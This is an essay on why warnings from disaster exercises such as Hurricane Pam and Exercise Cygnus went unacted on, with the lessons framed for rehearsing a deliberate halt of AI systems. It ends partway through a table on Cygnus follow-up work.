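# Pandemic and hurricane exercises whose warnings went unheeded, and what they imply for rehearsing an AI halt

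## How an exercise finding becomes a fix, or does not

In a disaster exercise, the people who would respond to a real emergency work through an invented one. Governments, hospitals and companies hold these exercises to test their plans, and afterwards someone records what failed. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* (Thornton, Iannotti and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 World Health Organization (WHO) survey in which 42 of 104 countries had tested their pandemic influenza plans this way within the previous five years.

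Four exercises became well known because similar real disasters followed them. In July 2004, federal and Louisiana officials rehearsed a hurricane flooding New Orleans in an exercise called Hurricane Pam, and Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005. British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in 2016. Two American exercises in 2019, the federal government's Crimson Contagion and the privately run Event 201, also dealt with pandemics, and Covid-19 arrived a few months later. The written records of all four exercises describe serious weaknesses, many of which remained when the disaster came. Sometimes this was because nobody listened, but there were also other kinds of failure, and they call for different remedies.

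The findings of an AI halt rehearsal will likewise help only if someone acts on them before a real order to stop arrives. An AI halt is a deliberate stop to the training or running of specified AI systems, ordered by a developer, a regulator or a state. It can range from one training run at one company to every system above a given size in several countries. A rehearsal might show that the only engineer who can shut down a cluster of machines is asleep, or that a hospital's triage desk stops working when the AI system behind it does. Someone would then have to change the rota or give the hospital a fallback.

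### What each type of exercise can reveal

The cheapest type is the tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a scenario without moving people or equipment. A facilitator presents the scenario in stages and puts problems to the group. In the WHO survey, 86 per cent of the countries used this format. It is good at exposing gaps in plans, such as two agencies that each expect the other to take charge, or reliance on an office that closed years ago. But it rarely exposes problems of speed, stamina or physical fit, because when a participant says "we would order more", the discussion continues as if the order had been placed. The Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) warns British planners about teams that too readily accept "their own optimistic rationalisations", and recommends independent, expert facilitators.

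In a command post exercise, staff work from their usual posts and communicate in real time, while the organisers simulate events in the field. Cygnus was one of these. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report*, more than 950 people took part over three days, communicating by email, telephone and meetings. The exercise was built around four simulated sessions of COBR, the British government's crisis committee. This format exposes overload. Some specialists in Cygnus had to support more than one local coordinating group at once, which a discussion around a single table would probably have hidden. But the organisers had set the times of the COBR sessions in advance, so the exercise could not show how quickly ministers would have convened. There was also no rolling news coverage, so the players had to guess how the public would react.

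In American usage, a functional exercise tests coordination and decision-making in real time while field operations are simulated, so it largely overlaps with the command post exercise. Under the *HSEEP manual* (2020), which sets out the exercise doctrine of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), controllers feed the players events from a timed script, a "simulation cell" plays the organisations that are not taking part, and evaluators compare what the players do with what the plans require. The exercise does not test whether supplies would arrive, because the controller decides when a simulated lorry arrives.

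A full-scale exercise moves real people and equipment, so it needs a large site and close attention to safety, according to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*. The Cabinet Office describes the British equivalent, the live exercise, as often the most expensive and time-consuming type. Small live tests are easier to run. On 11 September 2019, Chicago's health department held one without notice, in which staff collected simulated medicines as they arrived for work. Shields and Shipman-Amuwo (2019) report in *Public Health Preparedness Successes* that more than 140 people went through between 7.30 and 9.45, or about one a minute, a rate that a discussion could not have measured.

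Organisers often run several types of exercise in sequence. Crimson Contagion consisted of tabletop exercises in January and April 2019, a seminar in May and a functional exercise in August. None of the four famous exercises was full-scale, but that probably mattered less than one might think, because their main findings concerned missing plans, supplies, money and authority. Exercises held in an office can reveal such gaps well enough, and the trouble came later, when the gaps had to be fixed.

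### From finding to fix

Most exercises end in an after-action report, which records what an exercise or a real response showed and what should change. Its entries are lessons identified, meaning gaps that have been recorded but not yet fixed. A lesson is learned when the gap has been fixed and the fix has worked in a later test or event. The British government's *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance*, last updated in February 2025, uses a similar definition. It calls a lesson "learned" only when the planned remedy is complete and has passed an evaluation. Repeated proof in later exercises and real emergencies belongs to a further stage called embedding.

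Even careful writers blur the distinction between lessons identified and lessons learned. Public Health England presented its 22 detailed lessons from Cygnus as "lessons identified". Thornton and colleagues call the same lessons "lessons learned", though they insist in that paper on the need to act on exercise findings.

Turning a gap into a proven fix takes six steps: somebody observes the gap, somebody writes it into the after-action report, an owner accepts it, somebody funds the remedy, the owner carries it out, and a later exercise retests it. The British guidance divides the work into identification, prioritisation, implementation and embedding, and mentions money only among the "resources" that senior support brings. Funding should be a separate step because an owner can accept a finding in good faith but have no budget for it.

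In an invented case, a region's pandemic plan assumes that its hospitals can obtain 600 extra ventilators within a month, but the region has no contract with any supplier. If it holds a tabletop exercise without inviting anyone from procurement, the players may well say that they would order more ventilators and move on without noticing the gap. But if a hospital manager asks who the supplier is and nobody answers, the exercise has revealed that the contract is missing.

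An evaluator then has to write the finding down, and the wording matters. "The region should strengthen its surge capacity" (its ability to expand a service quickly beyond the normal level) is true but almost useless. A corrective action is a specific change with a named owner and a deadline, such as "The head of procurement should sign a contract for 600 ventilators by 30 September." The key findings of Cygnus tend towards the vaguer style. Public Health England repeatedly wrote that "consideration should be given to" something without saying who should consider it, although some of the detailed lessons do name a department.

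A report can also come late. The foreword to the Cygnus report is dated 13 July 2017, nearly nine months after the exercise. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since recommended that governments set out their findings within three months of an exercise and follow them with an action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

In the invented region, the report reaches the health authority, which assumes that hospitals buy their own equipment, while the hospitals assume that the authority buys for pandemics. To prevent this, the *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance* separates the "lesson owner", who noticed the problem, from the "action owner", who must solve it, and recommends a register that names both. A finding that has an owner may still get a low priority. In the guidance's sample scheme, officials score a problem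 from 1 to 5 on how much harm it would do and how likely it is to recur. A problem scored "critical" (5) for harm and "rare" (2) for likelihood lands in the second priority level, while one scored "major" (4) and "unlikely" (3) lands in the first, although both totals are seven. An official who reads likelihood as the chance of another pandemic could therefore put the ventilators behind many smaller problems.

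Suppose the head of procurement accepts the action anyway. The supplier wants an annual fee to hold production capacity in reserve, and the fee has to compete for funding with repairs to a leaking hospital roof. Nobody rejects the finding, but the fee is repeatedly deferred to the next year's budget request.

Even if the money comes, the remedy can still fail. Staff may mark the action complete after only circulating a draft contract, or they may sign with a manufacturer that has promised the same factory output to five other regions. A reviewer who checks only whether the work is on schedule will miss both mistakes, so someone also has to check whether the region could now get the ventilators.

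A small retest is enough to check the fix. An official calls the supplier one morning and asks for ten machines by the following evening, and a ward connects them to its oxygen supply. If this works, the region has solved the problem, at least for now. Contracts lapse and staff leave, so the region will have to repeat the test.

A system that keeps most findings at each step can still fix only a minority of them. If 80 per cent of findings survived each of the six steps, and the losses were independent, about 26 per cent would survive all six (0.8 to the sixth power). At 90 per cent a step, about 53 per cent would. These rates are invented, and real losses are surely not independent, since a determined minister improves the odds at every step from acceptance onwards.

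### The four exercises side by side

| Exercise | Date | Organiser | Scenario | Whom the findings bound | Time until the real disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam | July 2004 | FEMA, with the state of Louisiana | A strong, slow hurricane floods New Orleans | Nobody formally; federal, state and local agencies were still drafting a joint plan | 13 months |
| Exercise Cygnus | 18–20 October 2016 | Public Health England, for the Department of Health | Week seven of an influenza pandemic that affects up to half the British population | Nobody formally; the report suggested that organisations review the lessons | Nearly 3 years 5 months |
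| Crimson Contagion | January to August 2019 | US Department of Health and Human Services | An influenza virus spreads from China and 110 million Americans fall ill | The department could direct its own agencies, but not the states or other departments | Nearly 7 months |
| Event 201 | 18 October 2019 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, World Economic Forum, Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation | A new coronavirus passes from pigs to people and kills 65 million worldwide | Nobody | Nearly 5 months |

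The intervals for the three pandemic exercises run from the last day of the exercise to 11 March 2020, when the WHO declared a pandemic. Anyone who counts instead to the first public reports from Wuhan, at the end of December 2019, should take off about ten weeks. (Thornton and colleagues date Event 201 to 15 October; the organisers give 18 October.)

The column on who was bound matters most. Thornton and colleagues note that the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires designated British organisations to exercise and test their pandemic plans. But the foreword to the Cygnus report merely suggested that the "appropriate organisations" review the lessons and assess whether to do anything further. British officials therefore had to rehearse, but acting on the lessons was optional. The government's guidance since then, on both exercises and lessons, is also voluntary.

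These four exercises are famous because disasters followed them, and hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known, makes their warnings look clearer than they did at the time. Cygnus and Crimson Contagion rehearsed influenza, but the virus that came was a coronavirus. An exercise whose scenario never came true attracts no public inquiry, however badly people treated its findings. So we can learn from these four cases how findings get lost, but not much about how often.

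### Three meanings of "unheeded"

A warning may go unheeded because nobody in a position to act has read it. Dan Peters, in *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector*, reported evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that central government had kept the lessons of Cygnus secret from local government. Eight local resilience forums, the bodies through which local emergency services, councils and health bodies plan together, had taken part in the exercise, so some local officials knew at first hand what had gone wrong. The others did not have the report and could hardly act on it. Circulating it more widely would have fixed this at very little cost.

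Sometimes the owner of a finding reads it, agrees with it and never finishes the work. The work stalls at funding or execution, so circulating the finding more widely doesn't help. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) has a section headed "A lack of action" in its chapter on learning from experience. Failing to finish agreed work is what most people mean by an unheeded warning, and it is the failure for which it is fairest to blame somebody. An organisation that weighs a finding and records a reasoned decision not to act on it has heeded the finding, even if it decided badly.

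The remaining possibility is that the disaster came before anyone could have finished the fix. The annexes to the *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance* give typical times for different kinds of fix. A change to an existing plan takes one to twelve weeks. A measure such as training, which has to fit around other commitments, takes three to twelve months, and a complex problem that spans several organisations takes one to two years or more. These are rules of thumb, not measurements, but they help in reading the table. After Crimson Contagion and Event 201, there was time to correct a plan but far too little to rebuild a supply chain. After Hurricane Pam, there was barely the minimum time for a large reform. After Cygnus, there was time for almost any fix, since British organisations had nearly two years and eight months even counting from the date of the foreword.

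Lack of time is only a partial excuse for leaving a problem unfixed, because few fixes have to be made all at once. The British guidance asks that recommendations include initial, precautionary steps. For the invented region, these could be listing every ventilator it already owns and getting a telephone number that the supplier answers at night, and both would take about a week.

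## Hurricane Pam in 2004 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005

Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005. Water broke through the levees, the embankments that protect New Orleans, and flooded about 80 per cent of the city. In *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006), the White House counted 1,330 deaths across the region. In the Hurricane Pam exercise the year before, officials had spent eight days in Baton Rouge planning for a similar storm. Responders to Katrina used a good deal of what the participants had worked out, so it is a little unfair that Pam became, for many people, a symbol of how little exercises achieve, as Government Executive's *Disaster Drills* (2006) reported. The clearest failure concerned buses, and it began before the exercise.

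### Waiting for the money

In September 1998 Hurricane Georges headed straight for New Orleans and turned away at the last moment. The following autumn Colonel Michael Brown of Louisiana's emergency office (no relation to the Michael Brown who ran FEMA during Katrina) gathered federal, state and parish (county) officials to work out what Georges would have done if it had kept going. They soon agreed that a slow Category 3 hurricane, the middle of the five-point scale, would cause a catastrophe. On 14 August 2000 Brown asked FEMA to pay for a plan. FEMA did not respond at the time, according to *Hurricane Pam*, the chapter of the Senate's 2006 report on Katrina that traces this history.

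FEMA's next director, Joe Allbaugh, visited New Orleans in spring 2001, was surprised to find no federal plan and asked for a proposal. That October FEMA paid a contractor, URS Corporation, $97,000 to gather information. State and federal planners held their first project meeting in December, and in January 2002 FEMA headquarters told them there was no more money. Sean Fontenot, who ran planning at the state office, recalled in *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006) that the planners tried again in December 2002, after Hurricane Lili, and that FEMA refused again. In November 2003 General John Gordon, a White House adviser, came to New Orleans for a briefing and was "astonished" that the plan did not exist. On 17 March 2004 FEMA headquarters called to say it had money, which the planners had to spend by 30 September.

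Louisiana had waited for Pam for about four and a half years since the first meeting, or three years and seven months since the first written request. In January 2006 senators asked four people who had worked on Pam why it had taken so long (transcript in Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, 2006). Wayne Fairley, a FEMA regional official, said the only logical reason he could give was a lack of funds, and that a request made late in a financial year could wait up to two years for the next budget. The investigators also mention FEMA's transfer of staff to homeland security work, trouble over a subcontract with Louisiana State University, and disagreements between the state and FEMA about the project's scope.

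This delay probably did more harm than anything that happened after the exercise. Madhu Beriwal, whose firm Innovative Emergency Management (IEM) ran Pam for FEMA, estimated in *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006) that writing an emergency plan, training people in it and exercising it normally takes two and a half to four and a half years. If FEMA had paid for this work in August 2000, even the slowest schedule would have finished in February 2005, six months before Katrina. With a start in March 2004, even the fastest would have finished in September 2006, about a year too late. This is one contractor's estimate, but it suggests that FEMA lost the decisive time before the exercise had produced any findings that could be ignored.

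### Eight days in Baton Rouge

IEM had 53 days to prepare Pam, a job that would normally take six months to a year. FEMA thought the original 14-day version too expensive, so the planners cut it to eight days. Officials normally write a plan and then test it in an exercise, but with so little time, the planners had Pam's participants write the plan during the exercise. Fontenot objected at first, then agreed when he understood that the people who did the work in the field would write it. They would produce a "bridging document" to connect the existing parish, state and federal plans.

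Fontenot wanted a Category 3 storm, to show that a storm of that strength could cause a catastrophe. The National Weather Service gave him one with winds of 120 miles an hour and up to 20 inches of rain. It moved slowly, which builds a higher surge, and pushed water over the levees, flooding the city to a depth of 10 to 20 feet. IEM then calculated the damage parish by parish. The planners checked some of the results with local emergency managers, fearing that participants would otherwise spend the week disputing the numbers. This mostly worked, although some federal participants thought the death estimate was too high and others questioned the flood depths.

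For the first three days, only FEMA and state officials met, to discuss what the state would request before the storm and what the federal government would put in place. More than 300 people then worked for five days on what would happen after landfall. They came from about 50 organisations, according to FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004). Each morning they heard weather and damage briefings, then went to their rooms to work in groups. Six groups kept one topic all week, such as search and rescue, shelter or medical care, and three others took a new topic each day. A facilitator and a recorder in every room made sure the group filled in that day's part of a template. The shelter group worked out that the state would need about 1,000 shelters for 100 days, and found 784 of them.

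Pam was closest to a tabletop exercise. Fontenot explained that it had no formal evaluation because there was no finished plan to evaluate. The gaps participants noticed therefore went into a draft plan or session notes, and no evaluator turned them into a list of corrective actions.

The FEMA director, the governor and the mayor of New Orleans did not take part. Mark Wallace, who had helped Fairley design the exercise, told the committee's investigators that it was much less valuable because so few decision-makers attended, and that those three could have reached binding agreements on the spot. Fairley was less worried because he thought the officials who did come could take the findings back and help get decisions made.

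### Predictions and outcomes

Most of the Katrina figures below come from Beriwal's January 2006 comparison, which was made when the counts were still incomplete. Pam's figure for people needing evacuation after landfall comes from the Senate investigators, and the extent of Katrina's flooding comes from the White House.

| | Pam's prediction | Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 61,290 | About 1,100 known in Louisiana, with more than 3,000 people missing |
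| Share of people who left before landfall | 36% | 80–90% (an early estimate) |
| Flooding in New Orleans | 10–20 feet, from water flowing over the levees | 6–20 feet across about 80% of the city, after levees broke |
| People stranded | 200,000–300,000 in need of evacuation after landfall | Between 65,000 and more than 100,000 rescued by boat and helicopter |
| People displaced | 1.1 million in Louisiana | About 1 million on the Gulf Coast, mostly from Louisiana |
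| People in public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| People in Louisiana without electricity | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Debris in Louisiana | 12.5 million tons | 22 million tons |
| Hospitals | 15% affected across 13 parishes | All in New Orleans affected; 3 of 29 facilities in two parishes fully working after two weeks |

The death estimate was far too high (Senate investigators give an even higher estimate of 67,000), and the evacuation rate explains only part of the error. IEM assumed that 36 per cent of 1.9 million residents and tourists would leave, and that one in twenty of the roughly 1.2 million who stayed would die. If only a tenth to a fifth had stayed, as in Katrina, the same death rate would have meant roughly 10,000 to 19,000 deaths, still well above the known toll. Pam was also a worse storm for the city, because it moved more slowly and struck New Orleans directly,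 whereas Katrina passed about 15 miles to the east. Even so, IEM's death rate was probably too high.

FEMA announced that more than a million residents evacuated in the scenario, but the 36 per cent comes to about 684,000 people. The million presumably includes people who left after the storm.

Pam's planners assumed that water would flow over intact levees. In Katrina some levees broke, and a broken levee keeps letting water in after the surge has dropped. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the hearing, said that the state had left breaches out after FEMA cut the budget. Fontenot said instead that water flowing over the levees was enough to produce the flood he wanted. President Bush said on 1 September 2005 that he didn't think anyone had anticipated the breaches, but Fairley told the Senate committee that planners had always known that water could flow over a levee or break it. The mistake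 made little difference to people planning rescues and shelters, because the scenario already put up to 20 feet of water in the streets.

The estimate that 85 per cent of hospitals in the disaster area would be unharmed was a more dangerous error. Based on that estimate, it made sense for Pam's medical group to plan how to resupply hospitals around the state that were expected to take in many patients. But in New Orleans the hospitals themselves needed rescuing. The scenario did include backup generators running out of fuel, so participants had at least a hint that this could happen.

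### People without cars

Evacuation had once been the top priority. Under the August 2001 work plan, the contractor was to count the people who would have to leave, assess the existing evacuation plans and find pick-up points for those without transport. In May 2002 FEMA's regional office published a summary of a study that found about 100,000 people in greater New Orleans had no transport of their own. According to another document, apparently the city's, more than 57,000 households had no access to a car.

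When the money came in 2004, Fontenot and his federal colleagues proposed an exercise with 14 topics. FEMA called it too costly, and the state cut six of them, including evacuation before landfall. The planners still defended the decision after Katrina. Beriwal told the senators that for 20 to 25 years every hurricane exercise in the region had dealt only with evacuation, and that nobody had rehearsed the days after landfall. Fairley told the investigators that the state "felt that they had that segment in hand", meaning evacuation. State law also made Louisiana and its parishes responsible for evacuation, with FEMA in support.

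This argument was reasonable for evacuation by car, and the high share of people who drove out before Katrina supports it. But a better traffic plan doesn't help households without cars. Jesse St. Amant, the emergency director of Plaquemines Parish, told the senators that federal agencies at Pam "absolutely" knew that the city could not move these people. The shelter chapter of the draft plan assumed that school and city buses would carry them, which made the plan look complete when somebody still had to find the buses and drivers.

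### Thirteen months

IEM had a 120-page draft plan ready on 6 August 2004, two weeks after the exercise, and everyone involved knew it was only a beginning. The state wanted a second large exercise on topics the first had missed, including transport, communications, food and security, but never received the money. A smaller follow-up session planned for September did not take place because, according to the Senate investigators, FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel.

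The $15,000 figure comes from one source, an interview that Fontenot gave the committee's staff on 10 January 2006. In his written statement two weeks later, he gave no sum but explained that FEMA was paying for the work with end-of-year funds, which federal budget rules did not allow it to spend on federal employees' travel. So FEMA may have had money that it could not use for this purpose. The investigators criticised Louisiana for not filling such a small gap itself, which is fair if a state may pay for federal officials' travel. By August 2005 FEMA had committed more than $1.5 million to Pam, a hundred times the missing amount.

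The lack of travel money delayed the project by less than three months, not a year. About 100 officials met from 29 November to 3 December 2004 to continue work on shelter, housing and medical care. The Senate chapter omits this session from its account of the follow-up workshops, but Fairley, Fontenot and Beriwal all describe it. Nearly eight months then passed before the next workshop. Eric Tolbert, then FEMA's director of response, told investigators that he was "under no pressure to continue with it" because he had no money anyway. By his account, the prospects improved only after the Asian tsunami of December 2004, when FEMA's director became "obsessed with catastrophic events".

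Fontenot, meanwhile, was rewriting Louisiana's emergency plan to match the format of the new National Response Plan, the federal plan for coordinating departments in a disaster. He considered this the most important step, since each state agency would then have a federal counterpart to talk to. The rewrite also moved responsibility for transport from the National Guard to the state's transport department. He next meant to bring the responsible agencies together to go through the Pam material and work out how to fill the gaps. Fontenot, who came closest to being responsible for Pam's findings at the state level, left to join IEM on 31 May 2005, before he had done this.

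The July 2005 workshop in New Orleans was supposed to deal with the delivery of supplies, but the participants kept returning to buses. They needed them to carry rescued people from dry ground to shelters, and wanted them ready before the storm. According to the notes of the final briefing, on 29 July, they were "less than 10% done" with planning for transport. Joseph Matthews, the city's emergency chief, told them that New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers, and had not finished negotiating with other transport companies. The group wrote a timeline that called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in place 50 hours before landfall. (A FEMA transport supervisor at the workshop thought that the job would take 5,000 buses a day.)

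The timeline listed the supplier of the 600 buses as "Local/State/Federal". Collins asked the witnesses whether it had been clear who was responsible. Fairley, Fontenot and Beriwal all described the normal order, in which the parish provides what it can, the state adds to that, and the federal government supplies the rest on request. Fontenot then said that, as he understood the rules, the federal government would have no authority to provide its buses by the deadline, 50 hours before landfall, because there would be no disaster declaration yet. St. Amant had asked for this to change, so that a disaster could be declared before landfall. The Senate investigators found that no level of government had followed through on the buses.

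The last workshop, on medical care, ended on 24 August. IEM delivered a hasty draft of the transport plan to FEMA on 27 August, two days before Katrina struck. Officials had not yet begun the project's second phase, in which they would have checked whether they had the resources to carry out the plans.

### A calendar full of terrorists

In March 2003, FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, which focused mainly on threats other than hurricanes. Eight days before Pam began, the House Select Committee on Homeland Security held a hearing on terrorism exercises, *Practice Makes Perfect* (2004). A 2004 list of more than 200 homeland security exercises included only two hurricane drills, according to PBS News Hour's *Amid Widespread Criticism, Government Prepares for Next Hurricane Season* (2006).

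That figure seems to come from a government document of July 2004, which Lisa Myers described for NBC News in *Was FEMA ready for a disaster like Katrina?* The document listed 222 upcoming exercises, of which two, or less than 1 per cent, were on hurricanes. An NBC analyst added that both imagined a terrorist attack combined with a hurricane. Pam had no terrorists in it, so if he was right, the list left Pam out and was incomplete. It is still good evidence of the department's priorities.

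It is harder to say how much this mattered to Katrina. According to an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, the money and policies that followed the September 2001 attacks weakened the country's defences against natural disasters. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, compared FEMA's performance before and after it joined the Department of Homeland Security and considered many of the criticisms of the agency unfounded.

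Terrorism exercises could also expose weaknesses that would matter in a flood. A few months before Katrina, the department ran TOPOFF 3, with a mock biological attack in New Jersey and a simulated chemical attack and explosion in Connecticut. Both states' governors and the secretary of homeland security took part, which Collins contrasted with the absences at Pam. Government Executive's *Exercise months before Katrina showed gaps in response* (2005) reports that the department's inspector general found that officials at all levels did not understand the National Response Plan. Katrina was the first real catastrophe in which they had to use it, and the inspector general's review came out in December 2005, more than three months after the storm and too late to help. TOPOFF 3 also could not have revealed local problems in New Orleans, such as how many bus drivers the city had.

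### What responders used

In the last days before landfall, FEMA staff looked for the Pam plan. FEMA's director later recalled that the book was "flying everywhere". A briefing on 27 August warned that Katrina's effects would exceed Pam's projections. FEMA placed IEM's planners in the federal and state operations centres to remind people what they had agreed. On the night of 28 August, staff at the national coordination centre searched the plan for federal tasks and found several that nobody had addressed.

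Some of Pam's ideas worked during Katrina. Rescue crews used the "lily-pad" method that participants had invented, in which boats and helicopters drop people on the nearest high ground and go back for more, while others take the survivors on to medical centres. Louisiana opened medical centres like those the participants had designed, and its National Guard applied Pam's lessons about distributing food and water. In Plaquemines, St. Amant had an evacuation guide delivered to every home about a month before the storm and credited Pam for it.

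But the lily-pad method needed the buses to take people on from the dry ground where crews left them. The Senate investigators called it only half successful, because no vehicles came for many of these people, who were left for days without food or water. Planners also hadn't worked out how to evacuate flooded hospitals. At 5.30 on the morning of landfall, a member of FEMA's emergency team wrote to colleagues that this planning "was never completed".

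Beriwal, the head of the firm that wrote the plan, relayed a federal official's guess that responders had used almost 75 per cent of it to some degree. Her examples mix use of the plan with accurate prediction. Pam's participants expected a need for 200,000 trailers, and the government ordered 200,000 after Katrina, but this doesn't show that Pam prompted the order.

Beriwal and Fontenot both defended Pam as an unfinished planning process. Nobody had trained on the plan or tested it, and Fontenot had hoped only for "a 70 percent start". Their defence is a good answer to the claim that Pam proves exercises useless. It also explains why so many topics were still open, since the organisers had 13 months for work that normally takes years. It is a weaker excuse for the buses, because officials had known about the 100,000 people without transport since 2002 at the latest, so they had about three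 years to hire drivers.

### What the testimony can establish

Senate investigators concluded that officials had failed to apply far too many of Pam's lessons, and that the response could have been far better if they had completed the work earlier. House investigators also found that officials had not fully implemented the lessons, according to PBS News Hour. The White House reviewers, who looked only at the federal response, wrote that plans at every level had failed to account for catastrophes on this scale. They also warned that a situation can look simple "with the clarity of hindsight".

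The printed record of the January 2006 hearing does not show the four witnesses taking an oath, and even a sworn witness can vouch only for what he or she saw and did. The four were well placed to say when meetings took place, who attended and what officials knew about the danger, and documents support them on most of this, so the case on these points is strong. Federal, state and local officials knew before Katrina that New Orleans could flood and that many of its people could not leave without help.

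The witnesses could say much less about why nobody acted in time. None of them had decided FEMA's budget. Fairley said he wasn't part of that process, and Fontenot said he couldn't explain the wait. Fontenot had left the state before the July workshop, so he couldn't describe how participants divided responsibility for the buses. By the time of the hearing he worked for Beriwal. He and Beriwal both had an interest in Pam's reputation, and Fairley had an interest in FEMA's. Senator Joseph Lieberman complained that the White House had handed over only a small part of the documents the committee wanted, and that agency lawyers had stopped officials from discussing the White House. As a result, the record contains little from the people who made the decisions in Washington.

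Collins asked St. Amant whether the bus plan had failed because the storm came too soon, responsibilities were confused, or the disaster overwhelmed everyone. St. Amant replied that one could "pick any multitude of reasons", and named planning, coordination, funding and staff. He then settled on another, that Pam's lessons had never reached the public officials who needed them. That may be true of some officials, but the city's emergency chief, whose job it was to deal with the shortage of bus drivers, had explained it himself at the July workshop.

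Testimony also cannot show how Katrina would have gone without Pam, or with an exercise in 2001. New Orleans ordered its first mandatory evacuation as Katrina approached. Beriwal suggested that Pam's high death estimate had encouraged officials to press for evacuation, but she gave most of the credit to the forecasters and the media. Later events provide better evidence about the buses. In May 2006, months before Congress passed a law reforming FEMA, the city announced that it would use buses and trains to evacuate vulnerable residents before a storm, and it did so in 2008 as Hurricane Gustav approached.

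## Exercise Cygnus in 2016 and Covid-19 in the United Kingdom

The British government held Exercise Cygnus more than three years before Covid-19, so shortage of time explains very little of what went wrong afterwards, though it explains part of what went wrong after Hurricane Pam. The aftermath of Cygnus is also better documented, because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, could legally compel evidence and gathered more than 18,000 relevant documents for its first report. These include minutes and progress tables from the officials responsible for acting on Cygnus.

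### Three days of "swan flu"

Planning for Cygnus began in 2014, stopped that autumn because of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, and resumed in December 2015. The government released the report on the exercise only in autumn 2020, as Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020). In the scenario, a new influenza virus that the players called "swan flu" emerged in June 2016, and the WHO declared a pandemic in late September. When play began on 18 October, Britain was in the seventh week of its response. It had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it, and modellers had just warned that cases and deaths would come close to the government's worst-case figures. Up to half the population would fall ill, and 200,000 to 400,000 more people than usual would die. (A later passage of the report puts the excess at about 450,000, on the assumption that 1.5 per cent of the sick would die.)

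The organisers counted 957 participants from the health departments of all four nations, 12 other government departments, the NHS, eight local resilience forums and several prisons. Local groups spent the first day reporting upwards, and officials met that evening in COBR. The Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, chaired a meeting of ministers the next morning. Officials and ministers each held one more meeting on the third day.

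The main policy decision was to introduce population-based triage, under which a health service that can no longer treat everyone prioritises the patients most likely to benefit. Nobody had prepared a way to explain this to the public. NHS England announced that it was cancelling all planned operations, while Public Health England kept telling people to carry on as normal. A small focus group that read the messages afterwards thought some people would suspect a cover-up. One regional office of Public Health England posted that the country was "well prepared for Swan Flu".

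After the exercise, the agency concluded that British plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It grouped its 22 detailed lessons under four key learning outcomes. The country needed a single "concept of operations" setting out who would do what, because the existing plans were scattered across many documents, some of which referred to organisations that no longer existed. It also needed emergency legislation ready to relax rules that would hinder the response. Officials had to find out how the public would react to measures such as triage and mass burial, because the players had only guessed. Finally, some services lacked surge capacity.

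The report also included reassuring findings. Public Health England called the command structure "a sound basis" for a response and the planning system "robust", and wrote that the exercise had confirmed that the existing arrangements were robust. These statements are compatible with the report's main conclusion, since a good chain of command can exist alongside bad plans, but they made it easier for a busy reader to miss that conclusion.

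### Care homes, deaths and spare staff

The NHS's draft surge plan depended on what planners called reverse triage, in which hospitals would free beds by moving patients who could manage elsewhere into care homes or back to their own homes. Local responders doubted that social care could take these patients. They had no way to check, because private companies owned much of the capacity and nobody had a full picture of it. The Department of Health had designed a form for reporting spare places, but participants were unsure whether that department or the one for local government was responsible for the answers.

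In its report on the exercise, Public Health England asked for a method of measuring social care capacity and a study of how to expand it. Its suggestions, more concrete than most of the report, included contracts with hotel chains, reopening closed care homes, buying places from the larger providers, setting aside money in advance, and bringing back recently retired nurses and care workers. But the lesson on expansion did not assign the work to any department. Participants in the COBR meetings had given social care little attention, even though the hospitals' plan relied on it.

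The deaths in the scenario also exceeded what local services could handle. This was almost inevitable, because ministers had decided in 2010 to let local responders plan for fewer deaths than the national assumptions required. In one area, each council had its own plan for excess deaths, but there was no plan for the whole area. Local groups asked central government about storing and moving bodies and about the ethics of mass burial, and they considered the lack of central advice a major problem. Few people understood the procedures. Under the corresponding lesson, seven departments were to review the matter together. Sharing the task among them did not guarantee that it would be done, though officials did complete some of this work.

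The plans were also weak because many of them relied on the same reserves. At COBR, participants looked to the armed forces for medical staff, field hospitals, drivers, prison officers and people to keep order at pharmacies. But soldiers live close together and would have been falling ill themselves. Planners also assumed that volunteers would fill gaps in social care, although there was no national system for directing them. Planners' estimates of employee absence ranged from 30 to 50 per cent.

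None of these findings depended on the particular virus. A shortage of care-home places or mortuary space would matter in any severe pandemic, so it is too simple to dismiss Cygnus as a rehearsal for the wrong disease.

### The meeting and the board

In February 2017, four months after the exercise, a subcommittee of the National Security Council discussed pandemic influenza, and Theresa May, then Prime Minister, noted that it was the greatest risk the country faced. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, nobody at the meeting mentioned the central conclusion of Cygnus, that the country's plans were not good enough. The report's foreword is dated five months after the meeting, so ministers may not have seen the final wording of that conclusion. But ministers had chaired two of the exercise's four COBR meetings, and the participating organisations had held their debriefs, so the government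 hardly needed the finished report to know that the plans had failed.

The ministers did ask good questions three years before the first lockdown. They agreed that the government should consider whether having people in non-essential work stay at home would help, that planners should describe several kinds of pandemic instead of one, and that officials should look at more radical ways to control transmission.

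The government set up the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in March 2017 to do the work, with one chair each from the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health. The board's April 2017 plan covered much of what Cygnus had found but left out all three subjects ministers had just agreed on. The Inquiry holds both departments responsible for the omission.

| Task | Who had asked for it | State when Covid-19 arrived |
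|---|---|---|
| Draft pandemic bill | Cygnus report | Finished |
| Better management of excess deaths | Cygnus report | Partly finished |
| Surge plans for health and social care | Cygnus report | Unfinished |
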